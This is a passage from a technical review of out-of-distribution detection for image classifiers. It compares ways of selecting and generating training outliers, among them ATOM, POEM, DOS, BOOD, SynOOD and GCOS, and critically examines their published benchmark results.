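A fair test also requires both classifiers to use the same network, outlier loss and number of outliers per epoch (one pass through the ID training data). Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions. Chen and colleagues compare their method, ATOM, with ordinary outlier exposure using equal numbers of outliers. But ATOM also uses an extra class instead of the flattening loss and alters some outliers to make them harder to reject, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure the value of selection.

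In an early version of the test, Hendrycks and colleagues (2018) gave hard outliers extra weight. They used online hard example mining, which identifies the examples that are difficult for the network during training. Results improved on the hardest OOD images and got slightly worse on noise, though their discussion doesn't give the size of either change. They concluded that hard outliers don't necessarily teach a detector everything it needs. A likely reason is that hard outliers have the same local patterns as ID photographs, such as edges and smooth surfaces, so a detector trained mostly on them is less likely to learn to check for those patterns, which noise lacks.

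The same paper also has a result in favour of closer outliers. With text classifiers, preprocessing the outlier text to be closer to the ID text improved detection significantly. Without this step, the network could use easy cues to tell the two sources apart and satisfy the training objective in unintended ways.

### How ATOM, NTOM, POEM and DOS choose

Later methods drop the easy outliers altogether. An invented example shows how their choices differ. The earlier classifier for cats, dogs, trucks and ships now has an extra class, and each method picks three images from a pool of eight. One image shows a cat and shouldn't be in the pool.

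| Image | Kind | Probability of the extra class | The same as a logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Animal | 0.02 | −3.9 |
| Fox | Animal | 0.10 | −2.2 |
| Wolf | Animal | 0.20 | −1.4 |
| Lynx | Animal | 0.35 | −0.6 |
| Bus | Vehicle | 0.45 | −0.2 |
| Tractor | Vehicle | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| Brick wall | Texture | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Gravel | Texture | 0.99 | 4.6 |

At the start of each epoch, ATOM draws $N$ candidates at random from the pool. The current network gives each one a probability for the extra class, and ATOM sorts them from the lowest probability (hardest) to the highest (easiest). It then skips the first fraction $q$ of the list and trains on the next $n$ images. For CIFAR, $N$ is 400,000 and $n$ is 100,000. ATOM also trains adversarially. In half of each batch, it changes each outlier's pixels by up to 8/255 of the full range to make the network more likely to accept the image as ID. NTOM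 uses the same selection without these changes.

With $q = 0$, both methods pick the cat, the fox and the wolf. With $q = 0.125$, they skip one image and pick the fox, the wolf and the lynx.

POEM, by Ming and colleagues, looks for outliers near the ID-OOD boundary instead of those deepest on the ID side. It adds a linear layer on top of the network's features $\phi(x)$. The layer's output, $w^\top\phi(x)$, is a logit for "outlier", so a value of zero means even odds. Each candidate gets a boundary score, which is highest at zero:

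$$G(x) = -\,|w^\top \phi(x)|$$

The right weights $w$ are unknown, so POEM keeps a probability distribution over them and draws one set at random each epoch:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\sigma^{-2}\Sigma_p^{-1}\Phi y,\; \Sigma_p^{-1}\big), \qquad \Sigma_p = \sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^\top + \Sigma^{-1}$$

Here, $\Phi$ holds the features of recent training images, and $y$ holds their target logits, which are 3 for outliers and −3 for ID images. $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights before any data, and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed variance of the noise in the targets. The distribution is widest in the feature directions about which recent images give the least information, so drawing weights from it (Thompson sampling) leads POEM to try different kinds of outliers from one epoch to the next. After each draw, POEM scores 400,000 candidates, trains for an epoch on the 50,000 with the highest boundary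 scores, and updates the distribution with the new features.

If one draw gives the logits in the table, POEM picks the bus, the lynx and the tractor. Another draw might move the bus's logit away from zero and the wolf's towards it, and POEM would then pick the wolf instead of the bus. It skips the cat both times, as long as the cat's logit stays far below zero.

*DOS* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adds variety as a second criterion. DOS selects outliers at every training step instead of once per epoch. It takes a batch of candidates, extracts their features and rescales each feature vector to length one so that longer vectors don't dominate the clustering. K-means then groups the vectors into as many clusters as there are ID images in the training batch (64 for CIFAR). DOS trains on the outlier with the lowest extra-class probability in each cluster.

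| Method | Images picked |
|---|---|
| Random selection | Any three |
| ATOM or NTOM, $q = 0$ | Cat, fox, wolf |
| ATOM or NTOM, $q = 0.125$ | Fox, wolf, lynx |
| ATOM or NTOM, $q = 0.5$ | Bus, tractor, brick wall |
| POEM, one draw | Lynx, bus, tractor |
| POEM, another draw | Wolf, lynx, tractor |
| DOS, three clusters | Cat, bus, brick wall |

DOS covers all three kinds of image but still picks the cat, because choosing the hardest image in a cluster also selects any in-distribution image mixed into it. None of the methods searches for outliers near the class boundary.

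### ATOM against random selection

For a matched comparison, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained with ATOM's objective on randomly chosen outliers. The pool was 80 Million Tiny Images. The table shows FPR95 in percent, averaged over six OOD test sets, with ID images as the positive class.

| ID data | Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Attacked | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random outliers, adversarial | 2.7 | 42.3 | 44.3 | 65.2 |
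| CIFAR-10 | NTOM | 1.9 | 30.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 1.7 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random outliers, adversarial | 51.5 | 99.7 | 70.3 | 99.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | NTOM | 36.9 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 32.3 | 93.2 | 38.7 | 93.4 |

The corrupted column uses 75 versions of each OOD image, made with 15 kinds of blur, noise, weather and digital damage at five strengths. The detector has to reject the version it scores as most like ID data. In the attacked column, an attacker with knowledge of the network changes each pixel slightly to get the OOD image accepted as ID. The last column applies the corruption and then the attack.

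Selection lowered FPR95 in every column. On unaltered images, FPR95 fell by only one point for CIFAR-10, because it was already low, and by 19 points for CIFAR-100. Selection also roughly halved FPR95 under attack. Adversarial training was still needed, since without it NTOM accepted almost every attacked image. On CIFAR-100, even ATOM accepted over 90% of the corrupted images, so the improvement there has little practical value.

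The table has no matching row for random outliers without adversarial training, so it can't show how much selection contributes to NTOM's performance. On CIFAR-100, ordinary outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 49.2% and NTOM had 36.9%, but the two methods use different losses.

The test sets are a more serious limitation. ATOM, POEM and DOS were all tested on house numbers, textures and four sets of scene photographs (Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN). None of these is a near-OOD set for CIFAR, so the averages don't measure how well the methods detect near-OOD images, where hard outliers should help most.

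### How hard is too hard

Chen and colleagues also varied $q$. Because $n$ is a quarter of $N$, each setting trains the detector on a different quarter of the sorted candidates. The table shows FPR95 on unaltered images.

| Candidates used | $q$ | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest quarter | 0 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 44.4 |
| From 12.5% to 37.5% | 0.125 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 26.9 |
| From 25% to 50% | 0.25 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 32.4 |
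| From 50% to 75% | 0.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 32.3 |
| Easiest quarter | 0.75 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 38.6 |
| Random draw | n/a | n/a | 2.7 | 51.5 |

For the house-number classifier, harder outliers always gave better results. For the two CIFAR classifiers, the hardest quarter gave worse results than the next band. The gap was larger under attack, where FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 36.8% with the hardest quarter and 20.6% with $q = 0.125$. Chen and colleagues attribute this to near-duplicates of CIFAR images in the pool. Training the network to reject such images interferes with classification, as with the cat in the invented pool. The house-number classifier doesn't have this problem because its ID data don't overlap with the pool. The best setting for CIFAR is a practical version of the band of distances in their theorem.

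Results with a different pool support this explanation. ImageNet-RC consists of small crops of ImageNet images, which rarely show a whole object from a CIFAR class. With this pool, the hardest quarter worked best for all three classifiers. Ming and colleagues later found the same with NTOM, where raising $q$ from 0 to 0.125 on ImageNet-RC increased FPR95 from 4.4% to 7.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.0% to 23.1% on CIFAR-100. The best $q$ therefore depends on how clean the pool is, which is difficult to know in advance. Chen and colleagues chose $q$ using 10,000 other images from Tiny Images, averaging over unaltered and altered inputs. They therefore used 0.5 for CIFAR-100, although 0.125 did better on unaltered images.

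In the CIFAR-100 column, every quarter of the candidates beat a random draw from all of them, and even the easiest quarter did so by 13 points. Hardness can't explain that, and neither can near-duplicates, because the hardest quarter should contain most of them and still beat the random draw. Variation between training runs might explain it. Whatever the cause, the 19-point gain over random selection probably overstates what choosing harder images achieves.

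The claim that random draws waste training has better evidence. When Chen and colleagues trained on random outliers, the network soon gave most of the pool an extra-class probability close to 1. Such images barely change the network, as is also true of outliers with flat outputs under the flattening loss. Selection keeps the updates large but lengthens training. Ming and colleagues measured about 7.4 hours of training for NTOM and 5.0 hours for the energy loss with random outliers.

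### POEM against random and greedy selection

In 2022, Ming and colleagues compared POEM with random selection, using the same energy loss and the ImageNet-RC pool. They also ran POEM with NTOM's extra-class loss, which separates the effect of selection from that of the loss. The table gives FPR95 in percent on the same six test sets.

| Loss | Selection | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
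| Energy | Random | 4.6 | 19.3 |
| Energy | POEM | 2.5 | 15.1 |
| Extra class | NTOM, $q = 0$ | 4.4 | 20.0 |
| Extra class | POEM | 2.8 | 17.1 |

POEM's selection beat random selection by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on CIFAR-100. POEM's standard deviations across five training runs were 0.6 and 1.2 points, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, the complete POEM method beat NTOM by 4.8 points, with about 2.9 coming from the selection and 2.0 from the loss.

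Greedy selection, which takes the hardest outliers, looks weak here. On CIFAR-100, NTOM did no better than four methods that used random outliers and had FPR95 values between 19.3% and 19.5%. The four methods used different losses from NTOM, but this is still a poor result for a method that searches the pool for the hardest images.

Random selection might catch up with POEM if it used more images. When Ming and colleagues tripled the number of random outliers on CIFAR-100, FPR95 hardly changed (from 19.3% to 19.2%). But AUROC rose from 96.7% to 97.2%, which closed almost half the gap to POEM's 97.8% without selecting for hard outliers. Training with the extra random outliers took 8.9 hours, compared with 10.3 for POEM.

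POEM also needs a large pool to search, because with fewer candidates it has to select images farther from the boundary. Halving the pool on CIFAR-10 raised FPR95 from 2.5% to 4.2%, close to the 4.6% of random selection. Ming and colleagues call POEM insensitive to pool size because AUROC fell by only 0.1 points.

Performance also varies widely between test sets. A CIFAR-100 model that Ming and colleagues released had an FPR95 of zero on iSUN and one version of LSUN, 15.5% on house numbers and 49.9% on the other version of LSUN. The average over the six test sets mostly reflects performance on two of them.

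Ming and colleagues offer a theorem in support of boundary outliers, but in its model these outliers have no advantage over random ones. ID features follow a Gaussian centred at $\mu$, and outliers follow one centred at $-\mu$. The classifier's direction is the sum of the ID examples minus the sum of the outliers. The theorem shows that a lower bound on performance rises as the selected outliers get closer to the plane midway between the two centres. It doesn't include a comparison with random outliers.

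If each centre is three standard deviations from the plane, there are 1,000 dimensions, and the classifier gets 50 examples of each kind, it misclassifies about 2% of new inputs with random outliers and about 10% with outliers on the plane. The classifier needs to learn the direction in which the two Gaussians differ, and outliers on the plane carry no information about it. Deep networks don't learn by simple averaging, so this isn't evidence against POEM, but the evidence for POEM has to come from its experiments.

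### Whether greedy selection loses variety

If the hardest outliers resemble each other, picking them could leave parts of the pool unused. Jiang and colleagues tested this with a CIFAR-100 classifier and the 300K Random Images pool. They extracted features with a separate pretrained network and divided the pool into six clusters. They built three equal-sized sets of outliers: a greedy set of those with the highest predictive confidence, a uniform set drawn equally from all six clusters, and a set drawn from one cluster.

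The greedy set had nearly twice as many outliers from one cluster as from another. Training on the uniform set gave a much lower FPR95 than training on the single cluster, which left many OOD images with scores close to those of ID images.

These results show that a complete loss of variety is harmful, but the argument against greedy selection has two gaps. First, it compares the greedy set with a uniform set, although K-means clusters usually differ in size. If one cluster in the pool is twice as large as another, a random draw will be just as uneven as the greedy set, so the imbalance may come from the pool rather than from greedy selection. Second, the detection test compared six clusters with one, while greedy selection still drew on all six. A two-to-one imbalance could matter much less than losing five clusters.

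The full method provides stronger evidence. Jiang and colleagues measured the outliers that DOS picked during training and found them far more varied than the greedy ones but similarly hard. With the energy loss and the same pool, only the selection method changed:

| Selection | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.7 | 92.3 |
| NTOM | 84.7 | 52.4 |
| POEM | 55.7 | 87.1 |
| DOS | 29.4 | 94.1 |

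DOS beat random selection by 8 points of FPR95, while greedy selection left the detector barely better than guessing. POEM did 18 points worse than random selection, although it had beaten random selection in its original paper. Jiang and colleagues attribute POEM's decline to the small pool, which is consistent with the result of halving the pool in the POEM paper. With the extra-class loss, DOS also beat random and greedy selection on two pools.

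Variety may not be the only reason DOS outperforms NTOM and POEM. DOS chooses outliers at every training step using the current network, while NTOM and POEM choose once per epoch and then train on images that may no longer be hard. Jiang and colleagues found that detection got worse with fewer clusters, which supports variety as the cause. But DOS takes one outlier from each cluster, so using fewer clusters could also have reduced the number of outliers.

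The clustering method also matters a great deal. In a larger test, the ID data were ten ImageNet classes and the pool was the other 990. DOS with K-means had an FPR95 of 20.7%, compared with 28.5% for random selection with the same loss. Replacing K-means with agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, raised it to 38.4%. Using only the step that picks K-means' starting centres raised it to 48.2%. Both alternatives also spread the selection over the candidates, yet they did worse than random selection. Greedy selection did worst, at 52.6%. The pool's labels didn't overlap with the ID classes, so mislabelled ID images probably don't fully explain its failures.

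### Selection studies since 2024

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of methods that mark unfamiliar objects on the road pixel by pixel, found little research on how the choice of outliers affects detection. In recent work on image classifiers, researchers have mostly moved from selecting outliers by difficulty alone to also considering whether they are really outliers and which classes they resemble.

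*Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses human labels to identify ID images hidden in an unlabelled mix of ID and OOD data. One of its selection rules sets a threshold that accepts about 95% of ID images and picks the unlabelled images whose scores are closest to it. A person then assigns each image a known class or marks it as belonging to none of them. In the invented pool, the cat would become a useful ID example instead of a harmful outlier. The study also considers picking the highest-scoring images and combining the two rules. Labelling costs limit how many images any of these rules can use.

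*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also starts from a mixed pool, but without human labels. Earlier methods for this setting used clustering to find the ID images and treated everything else as outliers. The newer method sorts the pool into ID images, outliers and images it can't confidently assign, and leaves the last group out of training because those images are probably labelling errors. POEM would select many of them as informative outliers, since they lie near the ID-OOD boundary. POEM's choice is better when the pool is clean, but may not be when the pool is contaminated with ID images.

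*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) addresses classifiers that have many training images for some classes (the head) and few for others (the tail). An outlier that resembles a rare class is a particular problem, because the network has seen too few real examples to tell the difference. The method scores each outlier $\tilde{x}$ by its total probability for the tail classes:

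$$s(\tilde{x}) = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{tail}} p_c(\tilde{x})$$

It then selects equal numbers of outliers that resemble tail classes, outliers that resemble head classes, and outliers that lean towards neither. Suppose the classifier were trained on thousands of images of cats and dogs but only a few dozen of trucks and ships. Greedy selection from the invented pool would take only animals, which resemble the head classes. The new rule would also take the bus, which looks like a truck. Like DOS, it spreads out the selection, but across the classes that outliers resemble instead of across clusters of similar outliers.

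## Experiments that generate outliers near the boundary

Selection can only find outliers already in the pool, which may hold few images close to a given boundary. A generator can make such images as needed, often from the ID data alone. But generated images differ from photographs in realism, variety and fine texture, and any of these differences can affect detection as much as the outliers' position does.

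### A GAN that aims for the edge of the data

The GAN that Vernekar and colleagues tested on toy data comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They trained it together with the classifier. The generator $G$ makes images, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is a real training image. The joint objective is

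$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x'))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G}\big[\log(1-D(x'))\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the flattening loss from outlier exposure minus its minimum, $\log K$, so it is zero when every class gets the same probability. The last two terms are the usual GAN loss. Training adjusts the classifier's weights $\theta$ to minimise the first two terms and the discriminator to maximise the last two.

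The generator affects only the second and fourth terms. The second is low when the classifier's output is flat, so it pushes generated images away from the known classes. The fourth is low when the discriminator classifies an image as real, so it pulls them back towards the ID data. An invented example for the classifier of cats, dogs, trucks and ships, with $\beta = 1$, shows where these two effects balance.

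| Generated image | Class probabilities | $D$ | KL term | $\log(1-D)$ | Generator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 2.08 | −0.69 | 1.38 |
| Blend of cat and dog | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.27 | −0.69 | 0.58 |
| Noise | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Vague furry shape | 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.09 | −0.51 | −0.42 |

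The generator scores best with the furry shape, which is fairly realistic but belongs to no class. The cat-dog blend lies on the class boundary but scores badly because the classifier still gives trucks and ships very low probability. With only two classes, the classifier's output for the blend would be uniform, and the objective would favour the class boundary. In general, the GAN is trained to generate samples at the edge of the ID data, but in a two-class example this edge is easy to confuse with the class boundary.

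Lee and colleagues motivated this design with a two-class toy test. A classifier trained on 100 outliers spread over a square from −50 to 50 stayed overconfident near the ID data. When the 100 outliers came from a square between −20 and 20, the classifier was confident only on the ID data. Outliers in the smaller square are 6.25 times as dense, so the test changes density along with distance. They expected that more outliers from the large square would give a similar result.

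On real images, they compared the GAN with a classifier that used images of house numbers (SVHN) as outliers. The table gives FPR95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with in-distribution images as the positive class. The last column shows results with an added term that penalises the generator for making similar images.

| OOD test set | No outliers | House numbers | GAN | GAN with variety term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
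| SVHN | 86.3 | 0.2 | 74.6 | 86.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 86.4 | 90.1 | 65.0 | 55.2 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 86.0 | 89.5 | 60.9 | 50.9 |

The CIFAR-10 classifier trained with real house numbers as outliers learned to reject only house numbers. GAN-generated outliers worked better on the other two test sets, but house numbers vary little and are far from CIFAR-10. For a house-number classifier, real outliers drawn from varied CIFAR-10 photographs worked better than the GAN's samples, with an FPR95 on Tiny ImageNet of 0.0% compared with 1.0%.

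The variety term raised AUROC by 3 to 6 points on all three test sets, which fits Vernekar and colleagues' criticism that the GAN's samples cover only part of the boundary. Lee and colleagues considered the gains too small to justify the extra complexity and left the term optional.

The GAN's poor coverage can't explain why they found that an extra class works worse than flattening, because that comparison used real outliers and no GAN. A CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as its extra class had an AUROC of 5% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 32% for flattening. Both are worse than guessing, and the narrow pool of outliers is the likelier cause.

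Lee and colleagues also tuned the loss weight, batch size and learning rate separately for each OOD test set, using 1,000 of its images, and reported the best test result. Such images would not be available when tuning a detector for deployment.

### The GAN against real outliers

In 2018 Hendrycks and colleagues removed that advantage by running Lee and colleagues' code with its default settings and using one model for all the test sets. They then fine-tuned the same GAN-trained network on real outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. OOD images are the positive class here.

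| ID data | Training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No outliers | 32.3 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 37.3 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN, then real outliers | 11.8 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | No outliers | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | GAN | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | GAN, then real outliers | 49.0 | 77.9 |

The GAN raised AUROC slightly on both datasets but worsened FPR95 by five points on CIFAR-10. In this convention, FPR95 depends on the OOD images that look most like ID data, so the GAN apparently helped with the easier OOD images but not the hardest, which is the opposite of what outliers near the boundary should do.

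Real outliers gave much larger gains. The test doesn't include a network trained on real outliers without the GAN, so it can't show whether the GAN contributed to the final result. In the paper's main comparison, outlier exposure alone reached a lower FPR95 on both datasets, which gives no sign that the GAN helped, although the networks were trained differently.

The result is evidence against this particular GAN more than against near outliers. GANs of that period produced crude images, and Hendrycks and colleagues skipped Tiny ImageNet and Places365 because the generator couldn't make such images stably. They also tried a simpler method, using training images with added noise as outliers, but the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD images no better than before.

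### From feature vectors to generated photographs

Researchers then avoided the difficulty of making images by generating feature vectors instead. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, describe the main steps. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), from 2022, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples points from its low-probability tails. A small function $\phi$ turns the energy of each feature vector into a logit for "ID", and the added loss is

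$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log \sigma(\phi(E(z)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim \text{outliers}}\big[-\log\big(1-\sigma(\phi(E(z')))\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts a logit into a probability. The tails surround each class on every side, so some of the outliers lie between two classes and others lie on the outside.

Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis (NPOS), from 2023, does not assume that class features are Gaussian, since they often are not. It uses rejection sampling, which draws candidate points and discards the unsuitable ones. Both methods synthesize feature vectors, which enter the network after the layers that extract features, so the loss on them directly adjusts only the layers that follow, whereas a synthetic image passes through the whole network and can change what features it learns.

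Dream-OOD, also from 2023, makes such images with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give matching pictures and words similar vectors, encodes the prompt. Dream-OOD trains an image encoder so that the features of a cat photograph lie close to CLIP's vector for the word "cat". It then samples features from low-probability regions and substitutes one for the class name in a prompt such as "a picture of a cat". The diffusion model generates an image from the altered prompt.

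### BOOD

Low probability doesn't guarantee that a feature lies near a class boundary. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, kept Dream-OOD's encoder and diffusion model but changed how the features are made. The method has five steps:

1. Train the image encoder to match CLIP's class vectors. The predicted class is the one whose vector is most similar to the image's features.
2. Move each ID feature $z$ in small steps that increase its classification loss, and count the steps $k$ until the predicted class changes:
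$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.015$$
3. Keep the 5% of features with the smallest $k$.
4. Push each of these across the boundary and two steps further.
5. Decode the results into 1,000 images per class with Stable Diffusion, and train a new classifier on the ID data and these outliers with the energy loss that VOS uses.

Suppose features have two coordinates, and the encoder predicts "cat" when the first is larger and "dog" when the second is. Each step lowers the first and raises the second by 0.015, so the difference between them shrinks by 0.03. The prediction for a cat feature with a difference of 0.10 changes to "dog" after four steps, while one with a difference of 0.40 takes fourteen. BOOD keeps the feature nearer the boundary and moves it six steps in all, which leaves a difference of −0.08.

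The boundary in this procedure is the class boundary, and the finished outlier lies on the dog side of it. The procedure doesn't check that the outlier is outside the ID data. The outlier probably lands in the gap between cat and dog features if there is one, but it could be an ordinary dog example if the two classes touch. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that too many extra steps may carry a feature into another class, and their sample images show this happening.

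The main results use ID images as the positive class. The averages are over five OOD test sets for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | ImageNet-100 FPR95 | ImageNet-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, energy score | 80.2 | 77.1 | 48.7 | 89.5 |
| Lee and colleagues' GAN | 87.4 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 67.0 |
| VOS | 74.0 | 79.5 | 49.0 | 90.0 |
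| NPOS | 46.7 | 85.9 | 44.0 | 89.0 |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3 | 90.2 | 38.8 | 92.0 |
| BOOD | 10.7 | 97.4 | 35.4 | 92.4 |

On CIFAR-100, BOOD's FPR95 was 30 points lower than Dream-OOD's. The largest improvements were on house numbers (58.8% to 5.4%) and textures (46.6% to 5.1%). On ImageNet-100, the improvement was only 3.4 points, and BOOD did slightly worse than Dream-OOD on one of the four test sets. ReAct, a scoring method that clips unusually large activations and needs no outliers or retraining, had an FPR95 of 41.2% on ImageNet-100, within six points of BOOD's. On the textures test set for ImageNet-100, NPOS had an FPR95 of 9.0%, compared with 51.9% for BOOD.

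Liao and colleagues don't explain why the advantage nearly disappears on ImageNet-100. A control in the paper counts against the idea that a CIFAR network learns to recognise traces of the diffusion model. Training on images that the same generator decoded from the same boundary features before any push gave an AUROC of only 7.8%.

The five CIFAR-100 test sets contain house numbers, textures and scenes, so none is near-OOD. An appendix reports near-OOD results for ImageNet-100 on NINCO and SSB-hard, where BOOD averaged 64.9% FPR95 and 85.3% AUROC, compared with 67.2% and 82.1% for Dream-OOD. The table includes no other methods, not even a classifier trained without outliers, so it can't show how much either method's synthetic outliers help on near-OOD images.

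Liao and colleagues present generating outliers as a replacement for collecting real ones, but none of their tables includes a detector trained on real outliers. BOOD's 10.7% on CIFAR-100 is better than the 19.3% that Ming and colleagues got and the 37.7% that Jiang and colleagues got with random real outliers on similar test sets. But two versions of the same baseline differ by 18 points, so comparisons across papers are too unreliable to replace a direct test.

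BOOD also has to generate its images, a step that a ready-made pool avoids. Generating all 100,000 took about 7.5 of the procedure's 16.7 hours.

### SynOOD

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, aimed at the ID-OOD boundary instead. Their method, SynOOD, turns an ID photograph into an outlier by repainting it. For a photograph of a panda, a multimodal language model first lists everything in the scene except the panda, such as bamboo, a tourist or a railing. These words become the prompt for an inpainting diffusion model, which normally fills in missing parts of a picture. SynOOD lets it repaint the whole picture, but starts from a partly noised version of the photograph, so the colours and layout survive:

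$$z_T = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\, z_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_T}\;\epsilon$$

Here $z_{\text{in}}$ is the encoded photograph, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_T$ sets how much of the photograph remains. An ordinary ImageNet classifier computes the energy of the repainted picture. SynOOD then uses the gradient of that energy to adjust $\epsilon$ and repaints, three times in all. In one result, blue sky, clouds and vines replace an hourglass in a similar arrangement.

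The paper says the gradient moves the picture away from the ID data, but the printed loss does the opposite. That loss is $m_{\text{out}} - \log\sum_i e^{g_i}$, where $g_i$ are the classifier's logits, and minimising it lowers the energy, which makes the picture more ID-like. Either version could end near the boundary, since the prompt already removes the main object, but they approach it from opposite sides.

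SynOOD then trains a detector built on CLIP, which works differently from the classifiers described so far. An earlier method, NegLabel, compares each image with the names of the ID classes and with about 11,000 "negative labels", which are words for other things:

$$S(x) = \frac{\text{similarity to ID labels}}{\text{similarity to ID labels} + \text{similarity to negative labels}}$$

If the two similarities are 6 and 4, the score is 0.6. SynOOD assigns a negative label to each of 50,000 repainted pictures. It trains a small layer on top of CLIP's image encoder to bring each picture closer to its label, and separately adjusts the vectors of about half the negative labels. This is meant to make a picture of bamboo without a panda match "bamboo" better than "panda".

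With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, the results were as follows. ID images are the positive class.

| Test sets | NegLabel FPR95 | SynOOD FPR95 | NegLabel AUROC | SynOOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four common sets | 25.4 | 14.3 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| Near-OOD | 74.7 | 71.7 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Far-OOD | 25.7 | 17.1 | 94.3 | 96.2 |

FPR95 fell by less on near-OOD data (3.1 points) than on far-OOD data (8.6 points), although SynOOD's outliers are supposed to help most with OOD images that resemble ID ones. SynOOD's near-OOD AUROC of 77.6% is also lower than the 79% to 82% reached by four methods whose classifiers were trained on all of ImageNet. Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute this gap to having used only 50,000 ImageNet images.

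The gain on the four common sets is also uneven. FPR95 on Places fell from 35.6% to 12.1%, while on SUN, another collection of scenes, it stayed at 20.5%. SynOOD's lead over the best earlier method, which averaged 17.5%, was about three points, compared with about eleven over NegLabel.

### Which side of a class to place the outliers on

Work since BOOD and SynOOD disagrees on where synthetic outliers should go. Karzanov and Detyniecki place them on the outside of each class, away from the class boundary. Their method, GCOS, applies principal component analysis to each class's features, which finds the directions in which they vary most and least. It starts at the class mean $\mu$ and moves along a direction $v$ in which the features hardly vary:

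$$z_{\text{out}} = \mu + a\,v$$

The distance $a$ depends on a set of held-out ID images. GCOS scores each of their features by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the class mean relative to the spread in each direction. Along $v$ the score is $a^2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the variance in that direction. GCOS picks $a$ so that this score falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the held-out images' scores. If those percentiles are 20 and 27 and the variance is 0.01, $a$ lies between 0.45 and 0.52. If the variance were 1, $a$ would be ten times as large.

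The aim is to generate outliers that are stranger than most ID images, but not absurdly so. In a projection of the features, GCOS outliers lay on the outer sides of two neighbouring classes, while VOS outliers also filled the space between them. Karzanov and Detyniecki argue that the outer sides matter more, because a classifier without outlier training confidently assigns points there to the nearest class.

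They tested GCOS on four tasks in which the unfamiliar images come from the same domain as the training data. The table shows AUROC.

| Training | Coloured digits | Dog breeds | Industrial defects | Eye disease | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, energy score | 85.6 | 88.4 | 94.9 | 69.7 | 84.6 |
| VOS | 94.7 | 99.3 | 80.4 | 70.5 | 86.2 |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0 | 79.0 | 94.7 | 73.4 | 85.8 |
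| NCIS | 96.7 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 92.0 |
| GCOS | 99.5 | 99.6 | 95.6 | 79.2 | 93.5 |

NCIS refines Dream-OOD by modeling the shape of each class with a more flexible network. GCOS generates no images and had the best average, though NCIS beat it on industrial defects. VOS and Dream-OOD each made detection worse on at least one task, so synthetic outliers are not a safe default.

Two of the four tasks don't involve new classes. The unfamiliar digits are ordinary digits in different colours, and the defects are damaged examples of known objects. The table's rows for other scores without outliers also look inconsistent with the energy row. On industrial defects, the top logit has an AUROC of 55.3% and energy 94.9%, although negative energy can exceed the top logit by at most $\log K$. These rows may come from different networks or a different protocol. As with BOOD, no row uses real outliers.

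*BootOOD* takes the opposite approach and places outliers between classes. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, argue that near-OOD images tend to fall there. They mix the features of two ID images from different classes:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda) h_j$$

The method relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training, when the features of each class gather tightly around the class mean. The means end up at equal distances $m$ from the overall centre and spread as far apart as possible. A mixture of two class means is then closer to the centre than either of them:

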